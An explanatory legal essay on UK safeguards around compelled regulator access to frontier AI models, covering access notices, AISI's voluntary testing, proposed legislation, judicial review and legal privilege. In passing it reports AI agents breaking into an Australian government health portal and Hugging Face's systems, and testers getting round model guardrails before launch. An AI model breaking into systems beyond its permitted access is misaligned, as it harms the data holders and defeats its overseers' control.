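# Legal safeguards on compelled access to frontier AI models in UK law

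## Access notices and the proposals for frontier AI

An access notice is a written demand, under an Act of Parliament, for information, documents or access to a system, with a penalty for refusal. The statutes use other names, such as "information notice" and "assessment notice". Regulators issue most of them, and investigators such as the Serious Fraud Office issue some. Because recipients have to comply, UK law provides safeguards. For instance, a company can usually withhold its lawyers' advice, and a court can consider whether the regulator demanded more than it needed. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and no UK body yet has a statutory power to test one before its release. A Commons committee wants Parliament to create such a power, which would be subject to the same safeguards.

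The reach of a notice depends on the wording of the Act that authorises it. Under section 2 of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, the Serious Fraud Office can require a person to produce documents and answer questions. Newer Acts go further. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, remotely watch a service's algorithms run, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority order a firm to perform a specified test. None of the three Acts mentions model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model and allow anyone with a copy to run it.

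Penalties also vary. Defying a section 2 notice without reasonable excuse is an offence punishable by up to six months in prison. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ignoring an Ofcom notice can also be a crime. The effect of these penalties depends on what the company has in Britain, so a frontier developer with a London office and paying British customers has more to lose than 4chan, an American message board. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its information requests, and added £100 a day for up to 60 days. By then 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court.

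### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body created in 2023, has no power of this kind and tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It had tested more than 30 models by late April 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also point out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change that.

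The arrangement faltered in September 2026. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a new model. Its American developer, Anthropic, had restricted it to a set of US organisations. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure American systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to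 withhold models from UK agency*.

How much access AISI lost is hard to establish. De Zoete's letter also said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the most capable models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had dropped its request. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government.

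The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named one of those models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's story was about two other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example does not show whether they had resumed sharing. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports and may not be how long testers went without a model they would otherwise have had. Narayan was cautious about the future, saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

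The pressure in September came from the developers' home government. A British statute would not remove that pressure, but it would change the developer's legal position. If Washington only made a request, the developer could reply that UK law obliged it to comply with the notice. A binding American prohibition would be much harder to handle, because the company could not obey both the prohibition and the notice, and a British court might have to decide whether foreign law gave the company a reasonable excuse for not complying. Such a prohibition is a real possibility, as Business Standard also reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

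### What the committee proposed, and the government's position

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee praises AISI's work but warns that companies cooperate only by choice. Nothing obliges them to let AISI test a new model before its launch, to tell it about an incident, or to act if it thinks a model is unsafe and they do not.

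The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the regulator could require developers to have their safety claims checked externally. It could also pause high-risk training runs and tests, hold back or ban a release, and take a running service offline if nobody can control its risks. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would handle enforcement. The committee adds that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know what right exists to challenge those limits.

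Under this division of labour, the regulator would send the notice and punish refusal, leaving AISI free to keep working with developers as a scientific partner. But the people who understand the material would work at AISI rather than the regulator, and they could see it only if the regulator had a disclosure gateway, a statutory permission to pass on information it must otherwise keep confidential.

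Another problem, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes, is that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach" in its report's words. This slightly overstates the limit, because Parliament can legislate for foreign companies that serve people in Britain, as it did in the Online Safety Act, although collecting fines from them is harder.

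The government has moved some way towards legislation, though not clearly towards compelled access. In April Narayan said that regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use". By 12 October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". That day the Cabinet Office announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, but did not announce a power to test models.

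In November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a panel of select committee chairs, that AI was at a tipping point. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he wants international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage their risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI. He wants the international agreement to take the form of a "Manchester compact" for G20 leaders to sign in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The government therefore favours outside checks on developers, and its most developed plan for securing them is a treaty-like agreement. By convention ministers answer a select committee report within two months, so the formal response to HC 689 is due in mid-January 2027.

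Critics in Parliament want a statute sooner. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls for new legislation, mostly because of harms to equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Access to frontier models is a smaller part of its case, but IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports the committee's finding that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a dangerous one.

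Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a Lords exchange in which a peer complained that AISI had found ways round the safety guardrails of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway. If that account is right, it supports a power to delay a launch more than a power of access, because AISI already had access.

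Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw a different lesson from the events of the autumn. They think AISI should rely less on early access and do more to develop Britain's AI-testing industry and to research neglected problems, such as how to trace AI agents' actions.

### The sample notice

"Model access" could mean an hour with a chatbot or a copy of everything the developer owns, and the safeguards apply differently to each. An invented example makes the differences visible. Suppose that Parliament has passed an Act with a power wide enough to cover every item below, and that the new regulator serves this notice on a frontier developer with an office in London:

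1. Give testers query access to an unreleased model, including a version with its safeguards switched off.
2. Supply a copy of the model's weights.
3. Hand over existing internal test results, some of which the company's lawyers commissioned.
4. Hand over the report and the staff messages on an incident in which the company's AI agents reached real computer systems.
5. Answer written questions, and make staff available for interview, about why the controls failed.
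6. Supply logs of customers' conversations with the model.
7. Run a new test to the regulator's design and report the results.

Query access means that testers send the model prompts and study its responses, while the model stays on the developer's machines. Testers want the version without safeguards because refusals and filters hide what the underlying model can do, and a thief or a determined user may get past them. With the weights, testers could run and alter the model themselves, without the developer being able to observe them. They would also hold what may be the company's most valuable asset, and anyone who stole the weights could use them.

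The incident in request 4 has recent parallels. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* mentions one, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026 and gained access to files. Australian officials disclosed the breach only in September. After an incident like that, the most useful evidence is probably what engineers wrote to each other at the time and what they say when questioned. That evidence is also the most likely to expose the company or its staff to prosecution. Customer logs could show whether people are already misusing a model, but they also contain the words of people who have done nothing to attract a regulator's interest. Request 7 is for evidence that does not exist yet, so the developer has to use staff time and computing power to produce it, even though it may count against the developer.

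### Four ways to fight it

A developer that objects to a notice can refuse to comply, wait for the regulator to fine or prosecute it, and then argue that the notice was unlawful. English law often allows this. In *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), which concerned a man convicted of smoking on a train, the House of Lords held that a defendant can generally answer a criminal charge by showing that the rule or decision behind it was invalid. Boddington still lost, because the smoking ban was valid. But whether the defence is available depends on the statute. In *R v Wicks* (1997), the Lords refused it to a man who had ignored a planning enforcement notice, because planning law had its own system of appeals and the judges read the offence as covering any notice that looked valid and that no court had set aside. An AI access statute modelled on planning law would rule out the defence.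 Even where the defence is available, the developer risks the full penalty if its argument fails.

A statutory appeal is safer, but it exists only if the Act creates one. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, for example, the recipient of an information notice can appeal to a tribunal, which can review the facts and decide that the regulator should have used its discretion differently.

Judicial review is available even if the Act does not provide for it. The High Court examines whether the regulator acted lawfully, meaning that it had the power to issue the notice, followed a fair procedure and made a rational decision. The court does not decide whether the notice was a good idea. In England and Wales the developer needs the court's permission and must apply promptly, within three months at the latest. Judges normally refuse a claim if the developer had an adequate right of appeal and did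 not use it. If the developer wins, the court can quash the notice, so that it no longer has legal effect.

One such case bears directly on American AI companies. At a meeting in London in 2017, the Serious Fraud Office gave an officer of KBR Inc, a US engineering company, a section 2 notice demanding documents that the company held abroad. KBR sought judicial review, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that section 2 did not cover documents that a foreign company held outside the UK. If the weights in request 2 are on servers in the United States, an Act that does not expressly apply overseas could fail to cover them for the same reason, regardless of Convention rights.

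The last route is the Human Rights Act 1998. Section 6 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights that the Act makes enforceable in UK courts. The regulator and AISI would both be public authorities. A victim of a breach can sue, normally within a year, or can raise the right in other proceedings, so a developer would probably include this argument in its appeal or judicial review. Companies can be victims, since the Convention protects the property of "every natural or legal person". The employees in request 5 and the customers in request 6 can also be victims, although a customer may never learn that the notice exists.

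### Surviving challenge: a notice, regulations and an Act

A developer can challenge the notice, regulations that ministers made under the Act, or the Act itself, but the courts have much less power over the Act.

An access notice is easier to defeat than the legislation behind it. If a court quashes the notice or a tribunal sets it aside, the regulator keeps its power to issue notices and can soon send a narrower one. A court can also quash regulations if they go beyond what the parent Act allows, or if they breach Convention rights and the Act does not make the breach unavoidable. Losing regulations would do far more damage than losing a notice, because every notice that relied on them would be open to challenge.

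No UK court can quash an Act of Parliament for breaching Convention rights. Under section 3 of the Human Rights Act, a court can first read legislation compatibly with those rights "so far as it is possible to do so". In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), the House of Lords held that judges may read words into a statute or depart from its natural meaning, provided that they do not contradict a fundamental feature of it. A court could therefore read unwritten limits into a power to demand "any information". Where no compatible reading is possible, section 4 lets the High Court and the courts above it, but not tribunals, declare the provision incompatible. The declaration leaves the Act in force and does not bind the parties to the case. Ministers and Parliament then decide whether to change the law.

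The Belmarsh case of 2004, *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, produced both kinds of outcome. The government had been detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial under a 2001 Act, and ministers had made an order setting aside the Convention right to liberty to allow this. The House of Lords quashed the order but could only declare the Act's detention section incompatible with Convention rights, and the declaration did not by itself free anyone. Parliament repealed the section in March 2005 and replaced it with a system of control orders.

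Whether Parliament puts the detail of an AI access power in an Act or in regulations would affect how easily it could be amended or overturned. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that regulation must become more flexible to keep pace with the technology. This supports a short Act with detailed regulations that ministers can revise as models change, but regulations are the part a court can strike down. If the Act itself said that a notice may demand model weights, that provision would be slower to amend and much harder to overturn.

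Even then, the regulator could not use the power however it liked. Section 6 of the Human Rights Act excuses a public authority if an Act left it no way to avoid breaching Convention rights. An Act that says the regulator *may* demand weights usually does leave a way, because the regulator can ask for something less. So a developer's challenge to the Act could fail entirely, and the developer could still defeat request 2 of the sample notice.

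## How courts read a power that is silent about rights

An Act that lets a regulator demand "any information" rarely lists what the recipient may keep back. A UK court would not read those words to include a letter from the company's own solicitor, even though they literally cover it. Under the principle of legality, Parliament can override a fundamental right only expressly or by necessary implication, not through general words. Judges developed this rule, so it would survive a repeal of the Human Rights Act. For an AI access power, this rule determines which protections a developer would have even if the Act didn't mention them, and which intrusions the Act has to spell out.

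### Simms and the presumption

The best-known statement of the rule comes from *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Simms* (2000). Ian Simms and Michael O'Brien, who were serving life sentences for murder, said they were innocent and wanted journalists to investigate their cases. The prison authorities would admit journalists only if they promised not to publish what they heard. Read literally, the rules on visits were broad enough to allow this. The House of Lords held the policy unlawful because the rules' general wording had not taken away a prisoner's freedom to ask the press to challenge his conviction.

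Lord Hoffmann accepted that Parliament can legislate against fundamental rights, but said that it "must squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost". He said courts assume that MPs meant a broadly worded bill to leave basic rights alone, because they might have passed it without noticing everything it allowed.

No statute lists the rights that qualify. Judges have recognised access to the courts, freedom of expression, personal liberty and the confidentiality of legal advice, among others. In 2021 the High Court reinforced an old objection to general warrants, which let officials decide whose property to search. Privacy International, a campaign group, had challenged the intelligence services' use of broad warrants to hack computers, and the court held that general words in the Intelligence Services Act 1994 did not authorise such warrants.

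Courts give less protection to a right that exists only because a statute created it. In *R (O) v Home Secretary* (2022), a child with a statutory entitlement to register as a British citizen challenged the £1,012 fee, which far exceeded the £372 cost of processing. The Supreme Court upheld the fee because Parliament had created the entitlement and a later Act had authorised ministers to charge more than cost.

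"Necessary implication" is a demanding test. In *Morgan Grenfell* (2002), a case about a tax inspector's demand for legal advice, Lord Hobhouse explained that the express words of the Act, read in context, must show that Parliament meant to remove the right. It is not enough that removing the right would have been sensible, or that MPs would probably have agreed to it if asked.

The test would produce different results for different parts of the sample notice. Request 3 includes test results that the company's lawyers commissioned. The regulator could test the model without those results, even if they would be useful, so a court would not read the power as overriding the company's right to withhold them. In Request 5, the regulator asks staff why the controls failed. It could argue that a power to question people about failures would achieve little if anyone at fault could refuse to answer,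 and courts have accepted similar arguments about the privilege against self-incrimination.

### Why regulations are easier to defeat

Ministers cannot make up for an Act's silence about rights by writing clearer regulations. Regulations have only the authority the parent Act gives them, so a court looks for the clear words in the Act. Suppose an AI statute said only that "regulations may make provision about the information developers must supply", and the regulations then demanded "all legal advice about the model". The demand would be clear, but a court would probably hold that the Act did not authorise it.

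Lord Hoffmann's concern about scrutiny is also greater here. MPs can normally accept or reject regulations but cannot amend them, and the Commons last rejected a set in 1979. Regulations that MPs approve are still not an Act, and the courts can still review them.

*R (Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor* (2016) shows how a court can stop regulations on the wording of the power alone. The Lord Chancellor had drafted an order to deny civil legal aid to most people who could not show that they were lawfully resident in the UK and had at some point been lawfully resident for 12 continuous months. A 2012 Act let him "vary or omit services" from the legal aid scheme. The Supreme Court held that this allowed him to remove kinds of legal service, but not to exclude a group of people, as the order would have done. The order would also have amended the Act itself. The court said that judges should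 read a power to do this, known as a Henry VIII power, narrowly if its scope is in doubt. The claimants stopped the order while it was still a draft, so the court had nothing to quash.

An Act of 2007 let the Lord Chancellor set tribunal fees, and in 2013 he used that power to charge up to £1,200 for taking an employment claim to a hearing. Claims fell by roughly two-thirds. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the trade union UNISON argued that the fees were keeping people from enforcing their rights at work, and the Supreme Court agreed. It held that the Act plainly authorised fees, but not fees that created a real risk of shutting people out of the tribunals. It also held that a power to restrict a fundamental right allows no more restriction than its purpose justifies. The court quashed the fees order as unlawful from the start but left the Act in force, and the government had to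 repay the fees.

A similar ruling on AI regulations might not take effect at once. Since 2022, judges in England and Wales have been able to delay a quashing order or make it apply only to the future, so a court might give ministers time to replace the regulations.

Parliament can also override a court's ruling. In January 2010, in *HM Treasury v Ahmed*, the Supreme Court quashed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. Ministers had made the order under a 1946 Act that allowed whatever was "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain United Nations decisions. The judges held that those words were too general to authorise such severe interference with people's property and access to a court. Two weeks later Parliament passed an emergency Act that treated the quashed measures as valid. The people affected could still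 raise Convention rights but could no longer argue that Parliament had not authorised the freezes.

### AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The choice between an Act and regulations already arises in practice in the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The bill would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which impose security duties on organisations such as electricity suppliers, railways and some digital services. The UK Government's *Summary of the Bill* notes that these regulations do not cover the whole economy. The bill reached the Lords on 17 June 2026 and had two Grand Committee sittings in the first week of September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

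Several peers used that committee to raise AI. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to probe whether the bill's definition of a digital service included large language models and chatbots. Lord Birt wanted the bill to cover companies that create or distribute software, as another UK Parliament amendment paper shows. Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments connected with statutory powers for AISI. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links them to the July attack in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

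One proposed clause was titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". A related amendment from Lord Clement-Jones referred to regulations made under the clause, so ministers would have supplied at least some of the detail. The title suggests that the Institute (AISI) would have had enforcement powers, which the Commons committee's later plan does not give it.

In early September the minister refused to bring AI developers into the bill. This stopped the amendments at this stage, because a Lords Grand Committee does not vote and a single objection blocks a change. Mondaq reports that the government also rejected complaints that the bill covered too little of the economy.

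The position changed on 12 October, when Narayan promised amendments on "loss-of-control" risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes him as saying they would ensure "serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that incident reporting might apply only to the operators that suffer an attack.

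### The October clause

A week later the government tabled an AI clause that seems to go further than Polo expected, although published accounts disagree about how far. Smith (2026) argues against the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She says it would give very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for refusal. She adds that a model's developer could come within the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre used the model.

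In *Cyber security*, Miller takes the opposite side of the argument, that the bill is too weak, and describes a narrower power. He writes from HelmGuard, a company that monitors its own AI agents. He says the government could gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* also presents the amendment, tabled on 19 October, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them.

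Smith and Miller could both be right if the clause allows inspection and compelled testing only after an incident. A regulator could then use the clause to demand the incident report and put questions to staff, as in requests 4 and 5 of the sample notice. It could also order the new test in request 7 if the test would help to explain the incident. Query access to an unreleased model, as in request 1, would be much harder to justify unless that model had already been involved in an incident. A power triggered by incidents would therefore not replace AISI's voluntary agreements.

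If Smith is right that the discretion can be used without an incident, the clause would come close to the power the Commons committee wants. But the principle of legality would still apply, even to a broad discretion to inspect, so the developer could refuse to hand over its lawyers' advice unless the clause itself removed that protection.

Telecompaper reports that regulations and consultation with industry will follow the clause. Ministers could use regulations to define a reportable incident, set deadlines or specify the format of test results with little legal risk. They could also include safeguards for developers, but a later minister could remove those by making new regulations. A provision that overrides a fundamental right needs to be in the Act, because in regulations it would face the same legal challenge as the tribunal fees.

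Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. MPs did later debate the version of the bill that covered AI agents. Miller recounts that the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, and the minister said that he might have to write to her. A developer could cite that exchange as the situation Lord Hoffmann feared, in which Parliament approves words without knowing what they allow. The exchange would probably carry little weight by itself, because courts interpret the text that Parliament passed, and under *Pepper v Hart* (1993) they use a minister's statements to resolve an ambiguity only if the statements are clear.

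The bill was apparently not yet law at the start of December. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), which covered the Prime Minister's evidence of 30 November, reported that the government planned to pass it. A day later, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming".

### Vendor-related directions

Another part of the bill shows how the government writes safeguards into a security power. Amendments from the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra, printed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would create "vendor-related directions". These are orders about products from outside suppliers, given to providers of essential services or other organisations that ministers specify in regulations. If a power company ran its control room with an AI model that ministers considered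 a threat to national security, they could order the company to modify the service or stop using it.

The direction would bind the power company. The model's developer would be the "vendor", and these amendments would not oblige a vendor to give testers access to its model. The prospect of losing British customers might persuade it to cooperate, although ministers could use the power only to deal with a risk to national security.

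As tabled for Grand Committee, the power has several safeguards. The minister must consider the direction necessary and its requirements proportionate. The direction must give reasons and allow a reasonable time for any action it requires. Before issuing it, the minister must consult both the recipient and the vendor, so far as reasonably practicable. The minister can order them to keep the matter secret, but only after concluding that secrecy is necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security. Both Houses must normally approve the regulations that specify who can receive a direction, but urgent cases follow a separate procedure.

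The exceptions weaken these protections. The minister can withhold reasons or skip consultation if the minister considers that giving reasons or consulting would be contrary to the interests of national security. Necessity and proportionality also depend on what the minister "considers", so a court would ask whether the minister had a rational basis for that view. That test is easier to pass than persuading the court that the direction was proportionate. But if the direction interfered with a Convention right, the court would have to judge proportionality for itself.

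A written duty to consult can give less protection than the common law. In 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, under an Act that did not require it to warn the bank first. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that fairness required the Treasury to give the bank a chance to respond beforehand. Courts allow exceptions where a warning would defeat the purpose of the order, but judges decide whether an exception is fair. Under the vendor amendments the minister would decide, and a court would only review that decision.

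The vendor amendments expressly allow a direction to require action outside the United Kingdom, wherever the vendor is established. The Serious Fraud Office's power in the KBR case had no such wording, and an AI access power would need it to reach weights held abroad.

A safeguard in an Act is insecure if the same Act lets ministers amend it. The Lords' Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines the powers that bills give to ministers, reported on this bill on 21 July. Lord Clement-Jones then tabled two amendments in response to its recommendations. One would remove a power to change, by regulations, the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny required for codes of practice. The other would remove a power to change what the government's reports on the legislation must cover.

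The first of these matters more to developers, because ministers could use the power to reduce the scrutiny of their own codes. *Public Law Project* would not help developers much, since that decision depended on doubt about what the Act allowed, whereas the bill expressly lets ministers change these requirements. The committee reported three months before the AI clause appeared, so it could not have considered whether the clause leaves too much to regulations.

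### What courts will add and what the Act must say

A drafter can rely on the courts for some safeguards. Judges would protect legal advice even if an AI access Act did not mention it. They would also require the regulator to use the power for the Act's purposes, behave rationally and follow a fair procedure. The regulator would usually have to tell the developer what it wanted and consider the developer's objections before imposing a penalty. It would probably also have to hear objections before a planned test, unless delay would be dangerous.

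Other safeguards exist only if Parliament writes them. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although fairness sometimes requires them. It gives no right of appeal on the facts, and it does not require a regulator to get a judge's approval before sending a notice. Proportionality is not a general test in judicial review where no Convention right or other fundamental right is involved, and the Supreme Court declined to make it one in *R (Keyu) v Foreign Secretary* (2015). If Parliament wants every AI access notice to be proportionate, including a minor request for technical documents, it should put that requirement in the Act.

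Consultation on regulations is a partial exception, because courts can enforce a clear promise to consult. Ministers generally have no duty to consult unless a statute imposes one, which is why Lord Clement-Jones proposed a minimum of eight weeks' consultation on regulations and codes under the bill. But in 2007 the High Court held that the government had acted unlawfully when it backed new nuclear power stations without the "fullest public consultation" it had promised. Developers could make the same argument if ministers firmly committed to consult on the AI regulations and then did not.

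Commercial secrecy is probably the largest gap in a developer's protection. Courts have not treated a company's interest in secrecy as equivalent to legal privilege, and a statutory demand normally overrides a duty of confidence. A bank, for instance, must hand over a customer's records when a statute compels it to. A developer could cite *Ahmed* and describe its weights as property, but the comparison with a frozen bank account is weak because a regulator that took a copy would leave the developer with the original. The developer would do better to rely on Convention rights, or on express terms in the Act about how testers must store and delete the copy.

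Silence can also help the developer, because a regulator has only the powers that its Act gives it. If the Act authorised only demands for "information", the developer could refuse request 7 by arguing that it does not hold the results of a test nobody has run. That argument is stronger because Parliament expressly authorised compelled tests in another Act, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. A drafter who wants the regulator to be able to require new tests should therefore include that power expressly.

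Writing the safeguards down creates a risk if they do not cover every kind of request. If the Act protected legal advice from demands for documents but did not mention interviews, the regulator could argue that Parliament meant to leave it unprotected in interviews. Judges are wary of that inference where a fundamental right is at stake, but the developer might have to go to court to defeat it. A single provision covering every kind of request would avoid the dispute.

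## Legal professional privilege

Legal professional privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications made for legal advice or for litigation. It would be a developer's strongest protection against an access notice, because once a court finds that a document is privileged, it cannot weigh the public interest in disclosure. In *R v Derby Magistrates' Court, ex parte B* (1996), the House of Lords refused to let a man accused of murder see what his stepson had told solicitors years earlier, when the stepson was on trial for the same killing. *Three Rivers: privilege re-assessed* (Willink, 2005) quotes Lord Taylor's remark that if the law ever had to balance privilege against other interests, it did so "once and for all in the sixteenth century". An AI regulator therefore could not obtain a developer's legal advice by showing that the model was dangerous.

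The rule exists because people are more likely to tell their lawyers the whole truth if nobody can later use what they say against them. It protects the communications but not the facts they contain. A developer can withhold its email to a solicitor about a failed safeguard, but it cannot refuse to disclose the failure merely because it also told the solicitor about it.

English law divides the privilege into two branches. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client for the purpose of giving or getting legal advice, whether or not anyone expects a court case. Litigation privilege extends to communications with other people, such as expert witnesses, but only for a case that is under way or reasonably in prospect.

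### What counts as legal advice

Legal professional privilege covers legal advice only if it comes from a lawyer. Prudential, an insurance company, had taken tax advice from the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers and argued that advice on tax law should be equally confidential whoever gave it. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to two, leaving any extension of the privilege to Parliament. An AI developer may well ask policy consultants, auditors or testing companies what safety law requires, and a regulator could demand their written advice.

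In English law, privilege covers advice from in-house and foreign lawyers, so the advice of a general counsel in San Francisco has the same protection as a London solicitor's. But they must be acting as lawyers at the time. The mining company ENRC failed to establish privilege over emails with a qualified lawyer who was then its head of mergers and acquisitions, because he was working as a "man of business". Communications with a lawyer who runs an AI developer's policy team could be unprotected for the same reason.

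Two leading cases on legal advice privilege arose from the 1991 collapse of BCCI, an international bank. Lord Justice Bingham led an inquiry into how the Bank of England had supervised BCCI. The Bank set up a team of three officials, the Bingham Inquiry Unit, to manage its dealings with him, and the team instructed the law firm Freshfields. More than 6,000 depositors later sued the Bank and asked to see the papers.

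Much of Freshfields' work was helping the Bank present its evidence well. The Court of Appeal thought that this was not legal advice, because it did not concern the Bank's legal rights and obligations. The House of Lords disagreed in *Three Rivers (No 6)* (2004). It held that legal advice includes advice on what a client should sensibly do "in the relevant legal context", and that a public inquiry into how the Bank had carried out its statutory duties was such a context. If a developer's lawyers advised it on how to explain an incident to the regulator, their advice and earlier drafts would be privileged, but the explanation sent to the regulator would not be. A lawyer's opinion on whether customers would prefer a March launch would not be privileged either, because it would have no legal context.

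Copying a lawyer into an email does not make it privileged. In 2017 the Civil Aviation Authority publicly criticised the airline Jet2 for not joining a scheme for resolving passengers' complaints. Jet2 wrote to complain, and the regulator's managers and in-house lawyers discussed drafts of a reply by email. In a judicial review, Jet2 then asked for the drafts and the emails discussing them.

In *The Civil Aviation Authority v R Jet2.com Ltd* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the dominant purpose of a communication must be to give or get legal advice for it to be privileged, a point that Fountain Court (2020) describes as much debated until then. If a manager emails several colleagues and a lawyer at the same time for comments, the main purpose may well be to collect commercial views, in which case the email is not privileged. The lawyer's reply will usually be privileged if it contains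 legal advice. White & Case quote Lord Justice Hickinbottom's warning that those who want to rely on the privilege "should be expected to take proper care when they do so".

An AI developer's discussion of whether to release a model probably looks like those emails, with engineers, product managers and a lawyer in one thread. The regulator could obtain most of the thread, with the legal passages blacked out.

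### Who counts as the client

Under English law, only a narrow group of people count as the client when a company communicates with its lawyers. The BCCI depositors had also asked for documents that Bank of England employees outside the Bingham Inquiry Unit had prepared for Freshfields. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Court of Appeal ordered the Bank to disclose them. The court regarded the unit as Freshfields' client and, as HSF Kramer (2003) reported, treated information from other employees like information from an independent agent. According to Haynes Boone, this applies even if the company expressly authorised those employees to speak to the lawyers.

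After an AI incident, the client for the purposes of legal advice privilege might be only the general counsel and the few executives who deal with the solicitors. If the solicitors interviewed an engineer outside that group who had watched the AI agents reach an outside system, the privilege would cover any parts of the solicitors' notes that revealed what they were going to advise, but not the engineer's account.

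The Court of Appeal has since criticised this rule, which favours small companies over large ones because, in a small company, the person who knows the facts is often the person who instructs the lawyer. Passmore, Boylan and Brown (2018), in *ENRC Decision*, note that the court wanted to depart from *Three Rivers (No 5)* but left the matter to the Supreme Court. According to Kingsley Napley, the Serious Fraud Office chose not to appeal the case. The narrow rule therefore still binds the lower courts.

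### Litigation privilege and internal investigations

Once litigation is reasonably in prospect, a company can claim litigation privilege over communications with any employee or outsider if their dominant purpose is to conduct that litigation. The proceedings must also be adversarial, with one side making a case against another. The Bank of England could not claim this privilege because Bingham's inquiry was a fact-finding exercise.

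The Court of Appeal's *SFO v. ENRC* (2018) is the main authority on internal investigations. In December 2010 a whistle-blower told ENRC about alleged corruption at its subsidiary in Kazakhstan. The company hired lawyers to investigate and, some months later, forensic accountants to examine its books. In April 2011 its head of compliance predicted that the Serious Fraud Office would raid the company by the end of the summer. The SFO wrote in August to suggest that ENRC consider reporting itself, but said it was not carrying out a criminal investigation at that stage. The SFO later asked the High Court to declare that ENRC's documents, including the lawyers' notes of 184 interviews, were not privileged.

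The High Court mostly agreed with the SFO. The judge thought ENRC might have expected an investigation but had no good reason to expect a prosecution, because it did not yet know whether the allegations were true. She also found ENRC had gathered the material mainly to show the SFO or to improve its compliance.

The Court of Appeal reversed her on both points. It thought the evidence showed that a prosecution was "a real likelihood rather than a mere possibility". Mondaq quotes its finding that ENRC had litigation in reasonable contemplation when it began its investigation in April 2011, and certainly by the time of the August letter. The judges also held that trying to avoid or settle a prosecution counts as preparing for one. They thought it was in the public interest for companies to be able to investigate allegations before approaching a prosecutor without losing privilege. Litigation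 privilege therefore covered the interview notes and the accountants' review, although legal advice privilege did not cover the notes.

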